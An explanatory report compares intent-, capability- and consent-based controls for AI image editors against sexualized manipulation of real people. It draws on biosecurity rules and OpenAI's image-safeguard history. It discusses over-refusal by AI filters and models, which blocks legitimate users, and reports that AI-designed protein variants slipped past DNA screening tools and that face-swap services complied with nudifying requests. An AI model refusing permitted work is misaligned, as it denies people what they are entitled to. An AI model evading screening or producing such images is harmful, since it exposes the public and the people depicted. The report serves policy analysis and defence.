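# Telling legitimate photo editing from sexualized manipulation of real people in image-model policy

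## Six photo requests and three ways to control them

An instruction-guided image editor is an AI system that changes a photograph according to a typed request. For example, Google suggests typing "Remove Riley's sunglasses" in its Photos app. These editors can also make a clothed person appear undressed, and anyone with a photo of a colleague or neighbour can try. Company policies and laws on these systems have to allow ordinary edits of real people while stopping sexualized manipulation, meaning edits that make an identifiable person appear nude, more exposed or in a sexual situation without their consent. The resulting pictures can count as non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), a wider category that covers intimate pictures of a real person, genuine or fabricated, made or shared without that person's consent. An EU ban aimed at AI systems that make such images began to apply on 2 December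 2026.

### How an editor turns a photo and a sentence into a picture

*Instruction-based Image Editing*, a survey by Zang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), defines the task as transforming a source image into an edited one according to a text instruction. The basic edits it lists include adding an object, removing one and filling the gap with matching background, replacing one object with another, changing a colour, material or pose, and touching up a portrait. Longer requests combine several of these.

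Many editors are diffusion models, which learn to make pictures by undoing noise. An encoder first compresses the photo into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent z₀. During training, software mixes this latent with random noise ε in varying proportions:

z_t = √α_t · z₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

Here α_t sets how much of the picture survives at step t. A neural network predicts the noise from the noisy latent, the step number and a condition c. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and true noise. In an editor, c contains both the user's instruction and the source photo, so the network learns which parts of the photo a given instruction should change and which should stay. To edit a photo, the system starts from noise, subtracts the predicted noise a little at a time and decodes the result into pixels. Autoregressive models, the main alternative, build the picture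 piece by piece, predicting each piece from the ones before it. Some recent systems combine the two designs.

All of these designs invent what they appear to uncover. When an editor removes Riley's sunglasses, it paints eyes that suit the face, because the camera never recorded what was behind the dark lenses. When it removes a coat and the shirt under it, it paints a nude body in the same way, attached to a real, recognisable face.

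Editing models learn from examples, each with a photo, an instruction and a finished edit. *Pico-Banana-400K* (Qian, Bocek-Rivele and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Apple built about 400,000 examples for roughly $100,000. They took real photographs from a public collection, had one AI model write the instructions, had Google's editor Nano-Banana carry them out and had another model score the results. Their 35 types of edit include adding an object, removing an object, changing a person's outfit and adjusting a person's pose. Examples for one type can often be used for another. Zang and colleagues report that most teams create examples of adding an object by reversing examples of removing one, so the picture without the object becomes the "before" and the picture with it becomes the "after".

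A network trained like this has no separate undressing skill that a developer could leave out. It takes a coat off a person the same way it takes a parked car out of a street, by removing the object and filling in the area. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about nudification, its word for using AI to remove or alter clothing in a harmless picture. It describes the operations behind nudification as "individually benign and commonplace in legitimate tools and services". The paper also cites earlier work in which inpainting, which fills in a selected area, restored a model's ability to produce nudity after researchers thought they had trained it out. Research policy calls tools and findings that serve both legitimate and harmful ends "dual use".

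### The six requests

The following requests cover most of the difficulty. Assume that neither the colleague nor the ex-partner has agreed to the edit.

1. Add a dead grandmother to a wedding photo.
2. Remove a stranger from a beach photo in which people wear swimwear.
3. Show the user in a bikini that they may buy.
4. Show a colleague in the same bikini.
5. Put an ex-partner's face on a nude body.
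6. Blur the exposed body in a leaked picture.

A sensible policy would grant requests 1, 2, 3 and 6 and refuse requests 4 and 5. It is surprisingly hard to find a feature of the requests that separates the two groups.

Bare skin doesn't distinguish abusive requests from legitimate ones, since the beach photo is full of it and the edit is innocent. Neither does compositing, which means combining parts of several photos or adding and removing people in one picture. The grandmother edit and the ex-partner edit both place someone in a scene they were never in, and they take much the same skill. Models have improved quickly at compositing. Qian and colleagues left two-photo edits out of their October 2025 dataset because Nano-Banana did not perform them reliably enough, while Alibaba advertises that its Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 model can fuse separate portraits of two people into one coherent group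 shot. People plainly want such edits. *AI wskrzesi ci matkę, męża i psa* (Kasprzak, 2026) reports on Polish Facebook groups whose members ask strangers to "bring to life" photos of dead relatives, which for some of them is part of mourning. A rule against placing absent people in pictures would block request 1 as well as request 5.

Requests 3 and 4 are the hardest pair to tell apart. A user can word them identically ("show her in this bikini"), attach the same product photo and receive the same kind of picture. They differ only in who is pictured and whether that person agreed, and neither fact appears in the sentence or the image. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) studied 1,526 public conversations in which Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, had produced sexualized pictures at a user's request, and tried to count how many users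 had asked for pictures of themselves. The user wrote as the person in the photo in 57 conversations and about somebody else in 1,469. The researchers could not verify who was pictured, and they treat the wording only as a proxy for consent. They also found that many abusive requests asked for small changes to clothing, pose or fabric that look innocuous on their own.

Request 4 counts as sexualized manipulation because it makes the colleague appear more exposed without her agreement, but whether a bikini picture is "intimate" enough to be NCII depends on who is judging. Fontana and colleagues had three people label the same 200 conversations, and the three sometimes disagreed on this point.

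Request 6 asks for a leaked nude to be blurred. A filter that examines only the upload will refuse because the picture is NCII, even though the edit makes it less harmful and the person asking may well be the one pictured. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a test for editing systems that labels the uploaded image as safe or unsafe and, separately, the instruction as neutral, risk-reducing or unsafe in intent. Request 6 combines an unsafe image with a risk-reducing instruction, and they hold that a system should ideally allow it. Their scheme handles requests 2, 5 and 6 well, but it cannot distinguish request 3 from request 4 because consent is not a property of the image or the instruction.

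### Intent, capability and consent

Image editors can use three kinds of controls. An intent-based control is a rule or filter that depends on what the user is trying to do. A capability-based control limits what the system can produce, regardless of who asks or why. A consent-based control depends on whether the pictured person has agreed to the edit.

Legislators face a similar choice when they regulate the makers of such tools. Mai and colleagues contrast the laws of Texas and of England and Wales, which define a forbidden image generator by the intent behind it, with Minnesota's. Minnesota forbids the owner of a website or other service to let users nudify an identifiable person, whatever the service is for, but exempts tools that demand substantial artistic or technical skill. Under an intent-based law, investigators who seize an image generator without prompts or output files have to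 show what it was for. Showing that it can produce NCII is not enough, since many general-purpose models can. Under a law like Minnesota's, someone has to distinguish nudification from the ordinary operations that make it up, which Mai and colleagues list as an open research problem.

This section applies one crude rule of each type to the six requests and assumes that a system enforces it perfectly. The intent rule refuses any request whose words or pictures show a sexual purpose. The capability rule blocks any output that shows a real person nude or in swimwear. The consent rule permits an edit only if everyone pictured has agreed.

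| Request | Sensible answer | Intent rule | Capability rule | Consent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Grandmother at the wedding | Allow | Allows | Allows | Refuses |
| 2. Stranger on the beach | Allow | Allows | Refuses | Refuses |
| 3. User in a bikini | Allow | Allows | Refuses | Allows |
| 4. Colleague in a bikini | Refuse | Allows | Refuses | Refuses |
| 5. Ex-partner's face on a nude body | Refuse | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
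| 6. Blurring a leaked picture | Allow | Allows | Allows | Allows if the person pictured agrees |

None of the three rules gives the sensible answer for all six requests. The intent rule fails on the colleague's photo because that request uses the same words as the shopper's. The capability rule blocks both abusive requests, but it also blocks the beach photo and the shopper's request. Only the consent rule separates requests 3 and 4, but it fails for the dead woman and for the people on the beach, whom nobody can ask. One could add exceptions for the dead or for edits that don't change a person's body, but the second exception requires judging what the edit does, which is part of the capability rule.

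Real products combine these types of control. Google's Try-On tool lets shoppers upload a photo to see how a garment would look on them. Its rules require that the photo show the user or someone who has given permission, and they make the user "solely responsible" for obtaining that permission. This consent-based control relies on the user's word. Google adds a capability-based control by not supporting lingerie or bathing suits. Whatever its purpose, this limit prevents someone who lies about consent from putting a colleague in a bikini, but it also prevents an honest shopper from seeing herself in one.

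### Two ways to be wrong

Refusing the shopper is over-refusal, or blocking a request that the policy is meant to allow. Granting the request about the colleague is missed abuse. The table shows both errors even though it assumes perfect filters, and real filters add more mistakes. For over-refusal, Yang and colleagues gave Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image and OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini unsafe images from 11 categories, including sexual content, with instructions that would reduce the risk, such as blurring sensitive or identifying details. Each system blocked about a fifth of these edits. For missed abuse, Mai and colleagues cite a study that asked 155 face-swap services to put a face onto a nude image, which is almost exactly request 5. About 70% complied.

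Making a filter stricter usually reduces missed abuse but increases wrongful refusals, and making it looser does the reverse. The two errors harm different people. A user who is wrongly refused knows at once and can complain, rephrase or go to another product. Missed abuse harms someone who took no part in the request and may not learn of the picture until it has spread. Treating the two errors as equal would therefore be a mistake, but so would ignoring wrongful refusals, because some of the people refused are victims trying to cover up a leaked picture of themselves.

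### What happens to the people depicted

Research on victims of intimate images made or shared without consent finds harm well beyond the first shock. In a 2021 study cited by Fontana and colleagues, McGlynn and colleagues interviewed 75 participants and reported broken social ties, isolation and a sense of threat to one's existence.

Celebrities are no longer the typical target everywhere. *Operationalizing NCII* cites a 2026 analysis of nudification on the message board 4chan, *From Celebrities to Anyone*, which found that 55.8% of targets were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Some of that increase may come from comparing different websites, but the ex-partner and the colleague are clearly realistic examples.

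Sexualized manipulation mostly targets women. In late September 2026 Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched for the names of all 720 Members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked celebrity pictures or covert photos of women. They count 50 members as "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, of whom 46 are women, roughly one in six of the women in the Parliament. This broad category includes members whose portrait appears beside a link to a nudification app, and members whose names still turn up in search results for pages that have since disappeared. The researchers found manipulated sexual images that were live at the time for eight members, all of them women. Shultz's earlier audit of 5,872 members of national parliaments in the EU, *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (2026), published in September, used a similarly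 broad measure and found 138 women and nine men.

Shultz and colleagues see these pictures as a way to humiliate women and push them out of public roles. They cite research by the organisation HateAid, which found that 22% of women in politics who had experienced digital violence had considered giving up political work altogether. That research covers digital violence in general, not only fabricated images.

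## How biology controls dual-use research and DNA orders

Biologists faced this problem long before photo editors existed. A technique that helps one laboratory make a vaccine can help another make a weapon, and governments have spent more than fifty years writing rules meant to allow the first use and prevent the second. The distinction between judging intent and judging capability comes from those rules, and their record shows where each approach fails.

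### A treaty that turns on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of biological weapons, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA). Under Article I of the Convention, member states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire microbes or toxins of a type or in a quantity that has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes".

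The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention restricts germs by their intended use, a rule specialists call the general purpose criterion, and contains no list of forbidden germs. A laboratory may keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The ban also covers organisms discovered or built since 1972, so new biology has not made it obsolete.

The words about type and quantity keep the rule from depending entirely on what a government claims about itself. Doctors treat muscle spasms with minute doses of botulinum toxin, which would explain a hospital's small supply but not a tonne. But the Convention set up no inspectorate to find such a stockpile. The Soviet Union ratified the treaty and then ran a vast secret biological weapons programme, which Russia's president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged only in 1992.

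A purpose test for image software has the same strength and the same gap. An app that advertises undressing women fails it. A general photo editor passes because nearly everything people do with it is legitimate, but the test doesn't help decide individual requests, which may concern the dead grandmother or the ex-partner. The EU ban combines a purpose test with a capability test.

### Lists of risky experiments

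Scientists themselves wanted something more specific for research. In the United States the influential proposal was the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), by a committee of the country's main scientific advisory body. It picked out seven "experiments of concern", which are experiments that would:

1. show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
2. make a microbe resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
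3. make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
4. make a pathogen spread more easily;
5. change which species a pathogen can infect;
6. help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection;
7. help turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

All but the last of these categories are capability-based, meaning they describe what an experiment would produce, regardless of who does it or why. The committee wanted such experiments reviewed rather than banned. Committees that already oversaw genetic engineering at some 400 American institutions would have to approve the studies before they began. The National Research Council also wanted checks at later stages, including when scientists had results to publish, and its plan relied heavily on scientists governing themselves.

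The US government adopted a version of the idea in March 2012 for research it funded or carried out. Its policy used a list of 15 dangerous agents and toxins and a list of seven experimental effects that closely resembled the 2004 categories. A project came under review only if it involved something from both lists. Reviewers then had to judge whether others could directly misapply the results to cause serious harm and, if so, agree on a plan to reduce the risk.

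An image filter that blocks a picture only when it finds both a real person's face and a nude body uses the same kind of double condition. Requiring both avoids restricting most harmless work but misses whatever falls just outside one of the lists.

### The bird flu papers

When the government published that policy, a dispute over two papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus was reaching a critical point. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from one person to another. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier's team submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*.

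In December 2011 the US government's advisory board on dual-use research recommended that journals publish only the general conclusions of Kawaoka's and Fouchier's flu papers, leaving out the details that would let others repeat the work. Flu researchers announced a voluntary pause on such experiments the following month. In February 2012 experts convened by the World Health Organization favoured full publication. At the end of March the advisory board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers had been published by the end of June.

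Nobody accused either team of wanting a weapon. The US National Institutes of Health had helped pay for the research, and the scientists wanted to learn whether H5N1 could start spreading among mammals so that health authorities could watch for warning signs. Article I did not prohibit the work. The danger was that someone else might misuse the published details or that the virus might escape from the laboratory, and the researchers' good intentions did little to reduce either risk.

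Lists did better at identifying the work. H5N1 was among the 15 listed agents, and the listed effects included spreading more easily and infecting new species. But although the two papers fell into exactly the same categories, the board easily approved one and split over the other. Its members disagreed about how dangerous the viruses were to humans and how much the details would help public health, and the list covered neither question. The list was useful for identifying which papers needed debate, but the debate took months.

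Lists also fail to cover dangerous research on agents they omit. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to develop a contraceptive vaccine to control mouse populations reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even mice vaccinated against it. The US government's list of 15 agents, drawn up a decade later, did not include mousepox.

Both failures have counterparts in photo editing. Someone may ask for a picture of a colleague in a bikini as a joke, and the picture exposes her even though they meant no harm. A list of forbidden words or garments would miss many of the innocuous-looking requests that Fontana and colleagues found on X.

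### US research policy after the 2025 order

U.S. policy relied on lists of agents for more than a decade and then largely dropped them. In 2024, the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* replaced the 2012 rules with a single framework for dual-use research and for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. In May 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous, and ordered new rules. The government issued those rules in July 2026 as the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*.

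The new policy applies to research with any biological agent. It keeps seven outcomes, including making an agent more harmful, weakening immunity against it, helping it spread and recreating an extinct one. A project is dangerous gain-of-function research if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of these outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. A project can therefore meet this definition because of its aim or because of a result nobody intended. In *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, a bulletin for a federation of American biology societies, Cobb (2026) describes a shift in focus from a limited list of regulated pathogens to the potential consequences of the research.

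Federal agencies may not fund work that meets this definition. Work that merely could lead to one of the seven outcomes goes to an independent review body, which should give its recommendation within 90 days where practicable. Researchers must assess their own proposals and attest to the result in writing, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the attestations that report no concern. A scientist whose project unexpectedly enters a prohibited area must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. The policy does not restrict most purely computational research. Agencies have 180 days, ending in January 2027, to issue guidance, and the 2025 suspension remains in force until that guidance and the review body are in place.

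Giving up the list of agents made the rules harder to read. Even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will confuse matters, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' news digest *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The American Society for Microbiology objects that the broad categories will impede the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, says in *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, CIDRAP, that the country should invest in safe facilities instead of risking a ban on research that prevents and treats illness. This is a complaint about over-refusal, in this case of medical research. The critics have a point about vagueness, but the mousepox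 case suggests that returning to a short list of agents would not solve the problem either.

### How a company screens a DNA order

A committee can take months to review a written proposal for a research project. Companies that make DNA have to decide quickly and often about orders from strangers, which puts them closer to the position of a photo editor. A customer sends a sequence as a string of letters, and the company builds the matching molecule and ships it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the American effort to screen such orders to a 2002 demonstration in which researchers synthesised poliovirus chemically. Private organisations developed the first screening software in the mid-2000s, and companies used it voluntarily.

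On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new national policy on screening, under the same 2025 executive order. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from a provider of research training, describe the requirements. Once they are in full force, in October 2027, an order will go through these steps:

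1. A customer, such as a university laboratory, submits a sequence to a supplier.
2. The supplier passes any order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, to a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
3. The screener checks for "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. NIST maintains the list and the algorithm that define them.
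4. The supplier verifies who the customer is.
5. If the sequence raises a flag, the screener reports the order to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier reports any concern that it cannot resolve.
6. The supplier keeps its records for at least eight years.

The sequence check is a capability-based control because it concerns what the molecule could do in anyone's hands. The customer check concerns legitimacy and gives indirect evidence of intent, since an established vaccine institute probably wants a piece of a virus for the reason it gives. Neither check would work well alone. A strict sequence check would shut out vaccine researchers, who need parts of dangerous viruses. If suppliers checked only the customer, they would treat an order for a harmless enzyme with the same suspicion as one for a toxin. With both checks, suppliers look harder at the customer when a sequence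 is flagged, and most orders are never flagged.

Screening rules have also made allowance for false alarms. Many genes in a dangerous bacterium have nothing to do with disease, so a match to the organism does not prove a threat. Under the previous framework, from 2024, a supplier could exempt a sequence that met the definition of concern but posed no known risk of disease or toxicity, according to guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out goals for 2030 for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation that wants stricter screening. By then, it wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. It also wants DNA to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy.

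### What AI-designed proteins did to the sequence check

Screening software has traditionally compared DNA orders with known dangerous sequences. AI protein design tools can now write sequences that look unfamiliar but may still do the same job. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested how much this mattered. The team, led from Microsoft, used open-source AI to produce more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*. The researchers worked only with digital sequences.

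Thousands of the variants passed undetected. One tool missed more than 75% of the potential toxins, according to *Made-to-order bioweapons?*, a news story on the study. GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, reports that the researchers then worked with the software makers on updates, and that the tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial.

These percentages can't be compared directly, because the first is the worst result from a single tool and the second covers only the variants the team considered most dangerous. Nobody knows how many of the proteins would work, since they exist only as computer predictions. Still, the study shows that a new tool can make a filter much less effective by changing the material it screens, and that the filter's makers can recover most of the loss if someone first tests it and tells them about the problem.

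The team also placed the sensitive data with an international biosecurity organisation, which reviews requests for access, rather than publishing or withholding all of it. In 2012 the US advisory board had wanted a similar system for giving people who needed them the full details of the flu papers, but no workable one existed.

Screening of DNA orders is moving from checking organisms' names to checking what sequences do. In 2023, guidance from the US health department (HHS) recommended that suppliers look beyond regulated organisms to all sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, as knowledge allows, and have ways to catch sequences designed to get around lists. Image filters need a similar change, from looking for listed features to judging a picture's effect. A filter that looks only for nudity will pass a picture in which a colleague is fully covered but posed or dressed to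 look sexual.

### Who has to screen

Suppliers used to attest to their own compliance, but under the November 2026 policy, NIST will test screeners and suppliers with mock attacks. A laboratory can lose its federal funding for up to five years over false claims. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA in the customer's own laboratory. These machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

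But the policy binds only people and organisations that take federal research money. A supplier with purely private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and NTI notes that responsible firms have had to compete with those that skip it. Bills in both houses of Congress would require every supplier to screen. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a June 2026 open letter that asked for such legislation. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that American market-access requirements could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers.

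### One model with two kinds of access

AI companies have borrowed the combination of limiting outputs and vetting customers. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, so the company can offer it to everyone. Organisations that do biomedical research or cybersecurity work can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes.

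Fable's safeguards work like the sequence check, since they restrict biological and cybersecurity help for every user. The application for Mythos works like the customer check. A vaccine researcher blocked by the safeguards can apply for Mythos, which matters because such safeguards do block legitimate work. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* includes an earlier announcement that the company had revised Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false positives substantially. OpenAI has put biological safeguards even on its image models.

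An image company could copy the design. Its public editor would refuse to undress anybody, and film studios or lingerie brands could apply for a version with fewer limits after showing signed releases from their models. This would help professionals but not the shopper who wants to see herself in a bikini, because she isn't an organisation and has only her own word to offer.

### Does the comparison hold?

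Dual-use biology and photo editing differ in how bad the worst outcome is, how many people make requests, and whether anyone can ask the potential victim.

A short calculation shows why the size of the harm matters so much. Let p be the probability that a given request is abusive, H the harm from granting an abusive request, and B the benefit lost by refusing a legitimate one. Granting the request costs pH on average and refusing it costs (1 − p)B. Refusing is therefore the better choice when

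p > B / (B + H)

If the worst use of a DNA order is a million times as bad as a wrongly refused order, the supplier should refuse whenever the chance of abuse exceeds about one in a million. If an abusive photo edit is a thousand times as bad as a lost edit, the threshold is about one in a thousand. These ratios are only illustrations, and a person whose fabricated nude is circulating at work might well put the second ratio higher. But a single edit cannot start a pandemic, so the case for turning away large numbers of innocent users is weaker for photo editors than for DNA suppliers.

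DNA suppliers can also influence p by asking customers to explain flagged orders, which a genuine laboratory can usually do. Their customers are mostly institutions that order in modest numbers, and research can tolerate a delay of a day or two. A popular image editor, by contrast, serves members of the public who expect a picture in seconds. Vetting each user this way would cost more than most edits are worth and would require people to submit identity documents even for minor edits, such as brightening a holiday photo.

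Vetting would also be less informative for an image-editing service than for a DNA supplier. A supplier that confirms a vaccine institute's credentials learns something relevant to every order the institute places. Confirming that an image editor's user is a schoolteacher with a clean record reveals very little, because such a person might still sexualize a photo of an ex-partner. The risk depends on the user's relationship to the person pictured, which can change with every upload.

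A company can learn more from where a request is made than from who makes it. Users in the Grok conversations nearly always wrote about somebody else, while a clothing shop's try-on page probably attracts a very different mix of users. Because p differs, the two sites can reasonably answer the same request differently, even without checking individual users.

Biology also has a physical bottleneck, because a person refused by every DNA company still lacks the molecule. Benchtop synthesizers worry policymakers because they let people make DNA themselves, so the new rules require screening to be built into the machines. No equivalent control exists for an image model that someone has already downloaded and runs at home.

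Biological rules have to estimate risk to an anonymous public, because nobody could ask everyone a pandemic might reach for permission, and they contain nothing like a consent-based control. An edited photo of a colleague has one obvious potential victim, and she either agreed to the edit or didn't. An image policy that copied the biological rules would leave out the most informative question, which is whether the person in the photo consented.

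Several practices from biology still carry over. The most useful is to screen every request for what the output would be and ask about legitimacy only after a flag, as DNA suppliers do. Users would then face no questions about the vast majority of photo edits. An image editor would flag edits that leave a real person more exposed or sexualized, then ask about that person's permission instead of the user's credentials. The 2026 research policy's wording suits the first step well, because it would cover an edit with a sexualized result whatever the user intended.

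Outside testing is also useful for image models, since Wittmann and colleagues found failures in DNA screening tools that the tools' users could not have seen from ordinary orders. Coverage matters in both fields because rules that reach only careful companies send customers to careless ones. For sexualized manipulation, those customers are the people the rules are meant to stop.

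## OpenAI's image editor, from banning real faces to judging each request

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, at first refused to accept photos of real people. Between 2022 and 2026 it replaced that ban with a series of AI checks on each request. The newer approach can allow the grandmother edit and the beach photo, which the ban could not, but its success depends on how accurate the checks are.

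### The ban on real faces

OpenAI opened its image generator DALL·E 2 to a small group of testers in April 2022. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes two early limits meant to keep people from making deceptive pictures. The system rejected uploaded pictures that contained realistic faces, and it blocked attempts to create the likeness of public figures. The rule against uploaded faces was a very blunt capability-based control. It would have refused all six requests wherever a face was visible, including the one to blur a leaked picture.

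OpenAI also asked testers not to share photorealistic pictures with faces in them. After the testers had made more than 3 million images, OpenAI reported that fewer than 0.05% of those downloaded or publicly shared had been flagged as possible policy violations. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flags, or at most 15 violations per 100,000 such images. This rate is a poor measure of how many people wanted to abuse the tool, because OpenAI had invited the testers and the system blocked faces. The results do show that when violations are rare, most of what a filter flags is innocent, a problem that gets worse with scale.

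OpenAI lifted the ban in two steps. In mid-2022 it let testers share realistic faces of people who do not exist, after adding two safeguards against deepfakes, according to Vice's *DALL-E Is Now Generating Realistic Faces of Fake People*. In September it began accepting photos of real people. Users had complained that they missed trying outfits and hairstyles on themselves and changing the backgrounds of family photos. A reconstructive surgeon had been using the tool to show patients possible results, and filmmakers wanted to edit scenes with actors in them. These uses closely resemble requests 2 and 3, and the ban had blocked them along with the abuse.

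OpenAI said its filters had become better at rejecting sexual content and raised fewer false alarms. It also kept its rule against uploading pictures of people who had not consented. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022) pointed out that nobody knew how OpenAI would enforce this rule. Like Google's Try-On rule, it depended on users telling the truth about consent.

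### DALL·E 3 and the cost of a crude filter

DALL·E 3, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in October 2023, made pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) lists several overlapping safeguards against generating images of public figures. ChatGPT could refuse the request or remove the name when rewriting it, a blocklist caught particular names, and a classifier checked the finished picture for public figures. OpenAI added some of these after an early trial of more than 100,000 requests, in which about 3,500 images contained public figures, occasionally when the user had not named anyone.

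To catch sexual content, OpenAI built a classifier that checked every finished picture for what the card calls "racy" material. The first version was trained on labels taken from users' prompts and worked badly, because prompts that sounded unsafe often led to harmless pictures, which were then mislabeled. OpenAI cleaned up the labels, then pasted small racy patches into harmless pictures to teach the classifier to look at small areas. It also made a matching set with harmless patches so that the classifier wouldn't rely on signs of pasting.

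The first version of the filter caught 88.9% of racy pictures on OpenAI's main test and wrongly flagged 22.3% of harmless ones. The final version caught 88.1% and wrongly flagged 10.4%. On 64 especially hard pictures, many with only a small offensive area, the number caught rose from one to fifty (1.6% to 78.1%). Unlike a stricter or looser setting, better training can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, and here it halved false alarms with almost no drop in the catch rate. A filter that flags one harmless picture in ten is still poorly suited to checking holiday photos. This one also could not tell whether the person in a picture was real.

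OpenAI found that the model could also introduce sexualization itself. An early version sometimes produced a suggestive picture from an innocent request, such as one for a person enjoying a picnic, most noticeably when the picture showed a woman. To fix this, OpenAI reran flagged requests and used the classifier to steer the new picture away from whatever had triggered the flag. On prompts chosen to provoke the problem, the rate fell to 0.7%. Broad filters for sexual imagery in the training data had also removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, which made the model worse at depicting them, so OpenAI loosened those filters and relied more on narrower ones.

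### What changed in March 2025

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Users could upload one or more photos and describe the change they wanted. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) promised tighter restrictions when uploads showed real people, with especially strong safeguards around nudity and graphic violence. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) sets out the rules for different groups of people.

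Users could edit photos of real adults, but not to create erotic content, graphic violence or other forbidden material. OpenAI described extra safeguards against non-consensual intimate imagery and "any type of sexual deepfakes".

Users could not edit realistic photos of children. A classifier sorted each upload into one of three groups: no realistic person, a realistic adult or a realistic child. A photo that contained both an adult and a child counted as a child's photo, and OpenAI set the classifier to choose "child" in doubtful cases. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, it correctly labelled 97% of the children but only 77.6% of the adults, and one in five of the pictures it labelled "child" belonged in another group. So a flower girl in the frame would have stopped the grandmother edit, and a young-looking bridesmaid might have too. OpenAI knowingly accepted these refusals, which seems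 right given that the opposite mistake could allow sexualized edits of children's photos.

ChatGPT was no longer barred from depicting adult public figures. It could depict them from a name alone, under the same rules as edits of uploaded photos, and public figures who objected could opt out.

### Jang's case for precise refusals

In May 2024, when OpenAI was reconsidering its ban on sexual content, Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behaviour, had already ruled out sexual images that use a real person's likeness. Michigan Public (2024) quotes her saying that "enabling deepfakes is out of the question, period". She left open whether users might one day make other pictures that some people would call porn.

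In the week of the 2025 launch, Jang (2025) defended the looser rules in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She wrote that OpenAI was moving "from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach". She argued that broad bans always feel safest to the people who write them, because they can picture the scandal but never see the edits users were kept from making. She thought it was a mistake to make users justify every joke or small pleasure against a hypothetical worst case. She also thought that staff at an AI company can't foresee what people will use a tool for and shouldn't decide what others may create.

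Her best example is that the earlier model, without clear guidelines, had refused requests to make a person in a picture heavier or to make someone's eyes look more Asian. The refusals implied that being heavy or looking Asian was offensive. For public figures, she preferred an opt-out list to having OpenAI decide who was important enough to protect. For minors, she kept the cautious approach.

In BGR's *ChatGPT celebrity deepfakes are going viral* (2025), Chris Smith complained that the opt-out puts the work on the people depicted, and asked why OpenAI had not told them where to find the list before the launch. In a 2025 piece for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), Kieran Lindsay argued that a more powerful, more accessible and less censored tool could only add to fears about deepfakes, and observed that politicians seemed either not to have opted out or not to know that they could.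 The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggests possible motives that Jang did not mention: competition from xAI, which placed almost no restrictions on its image generator, and the turn against content moderation in American politics.

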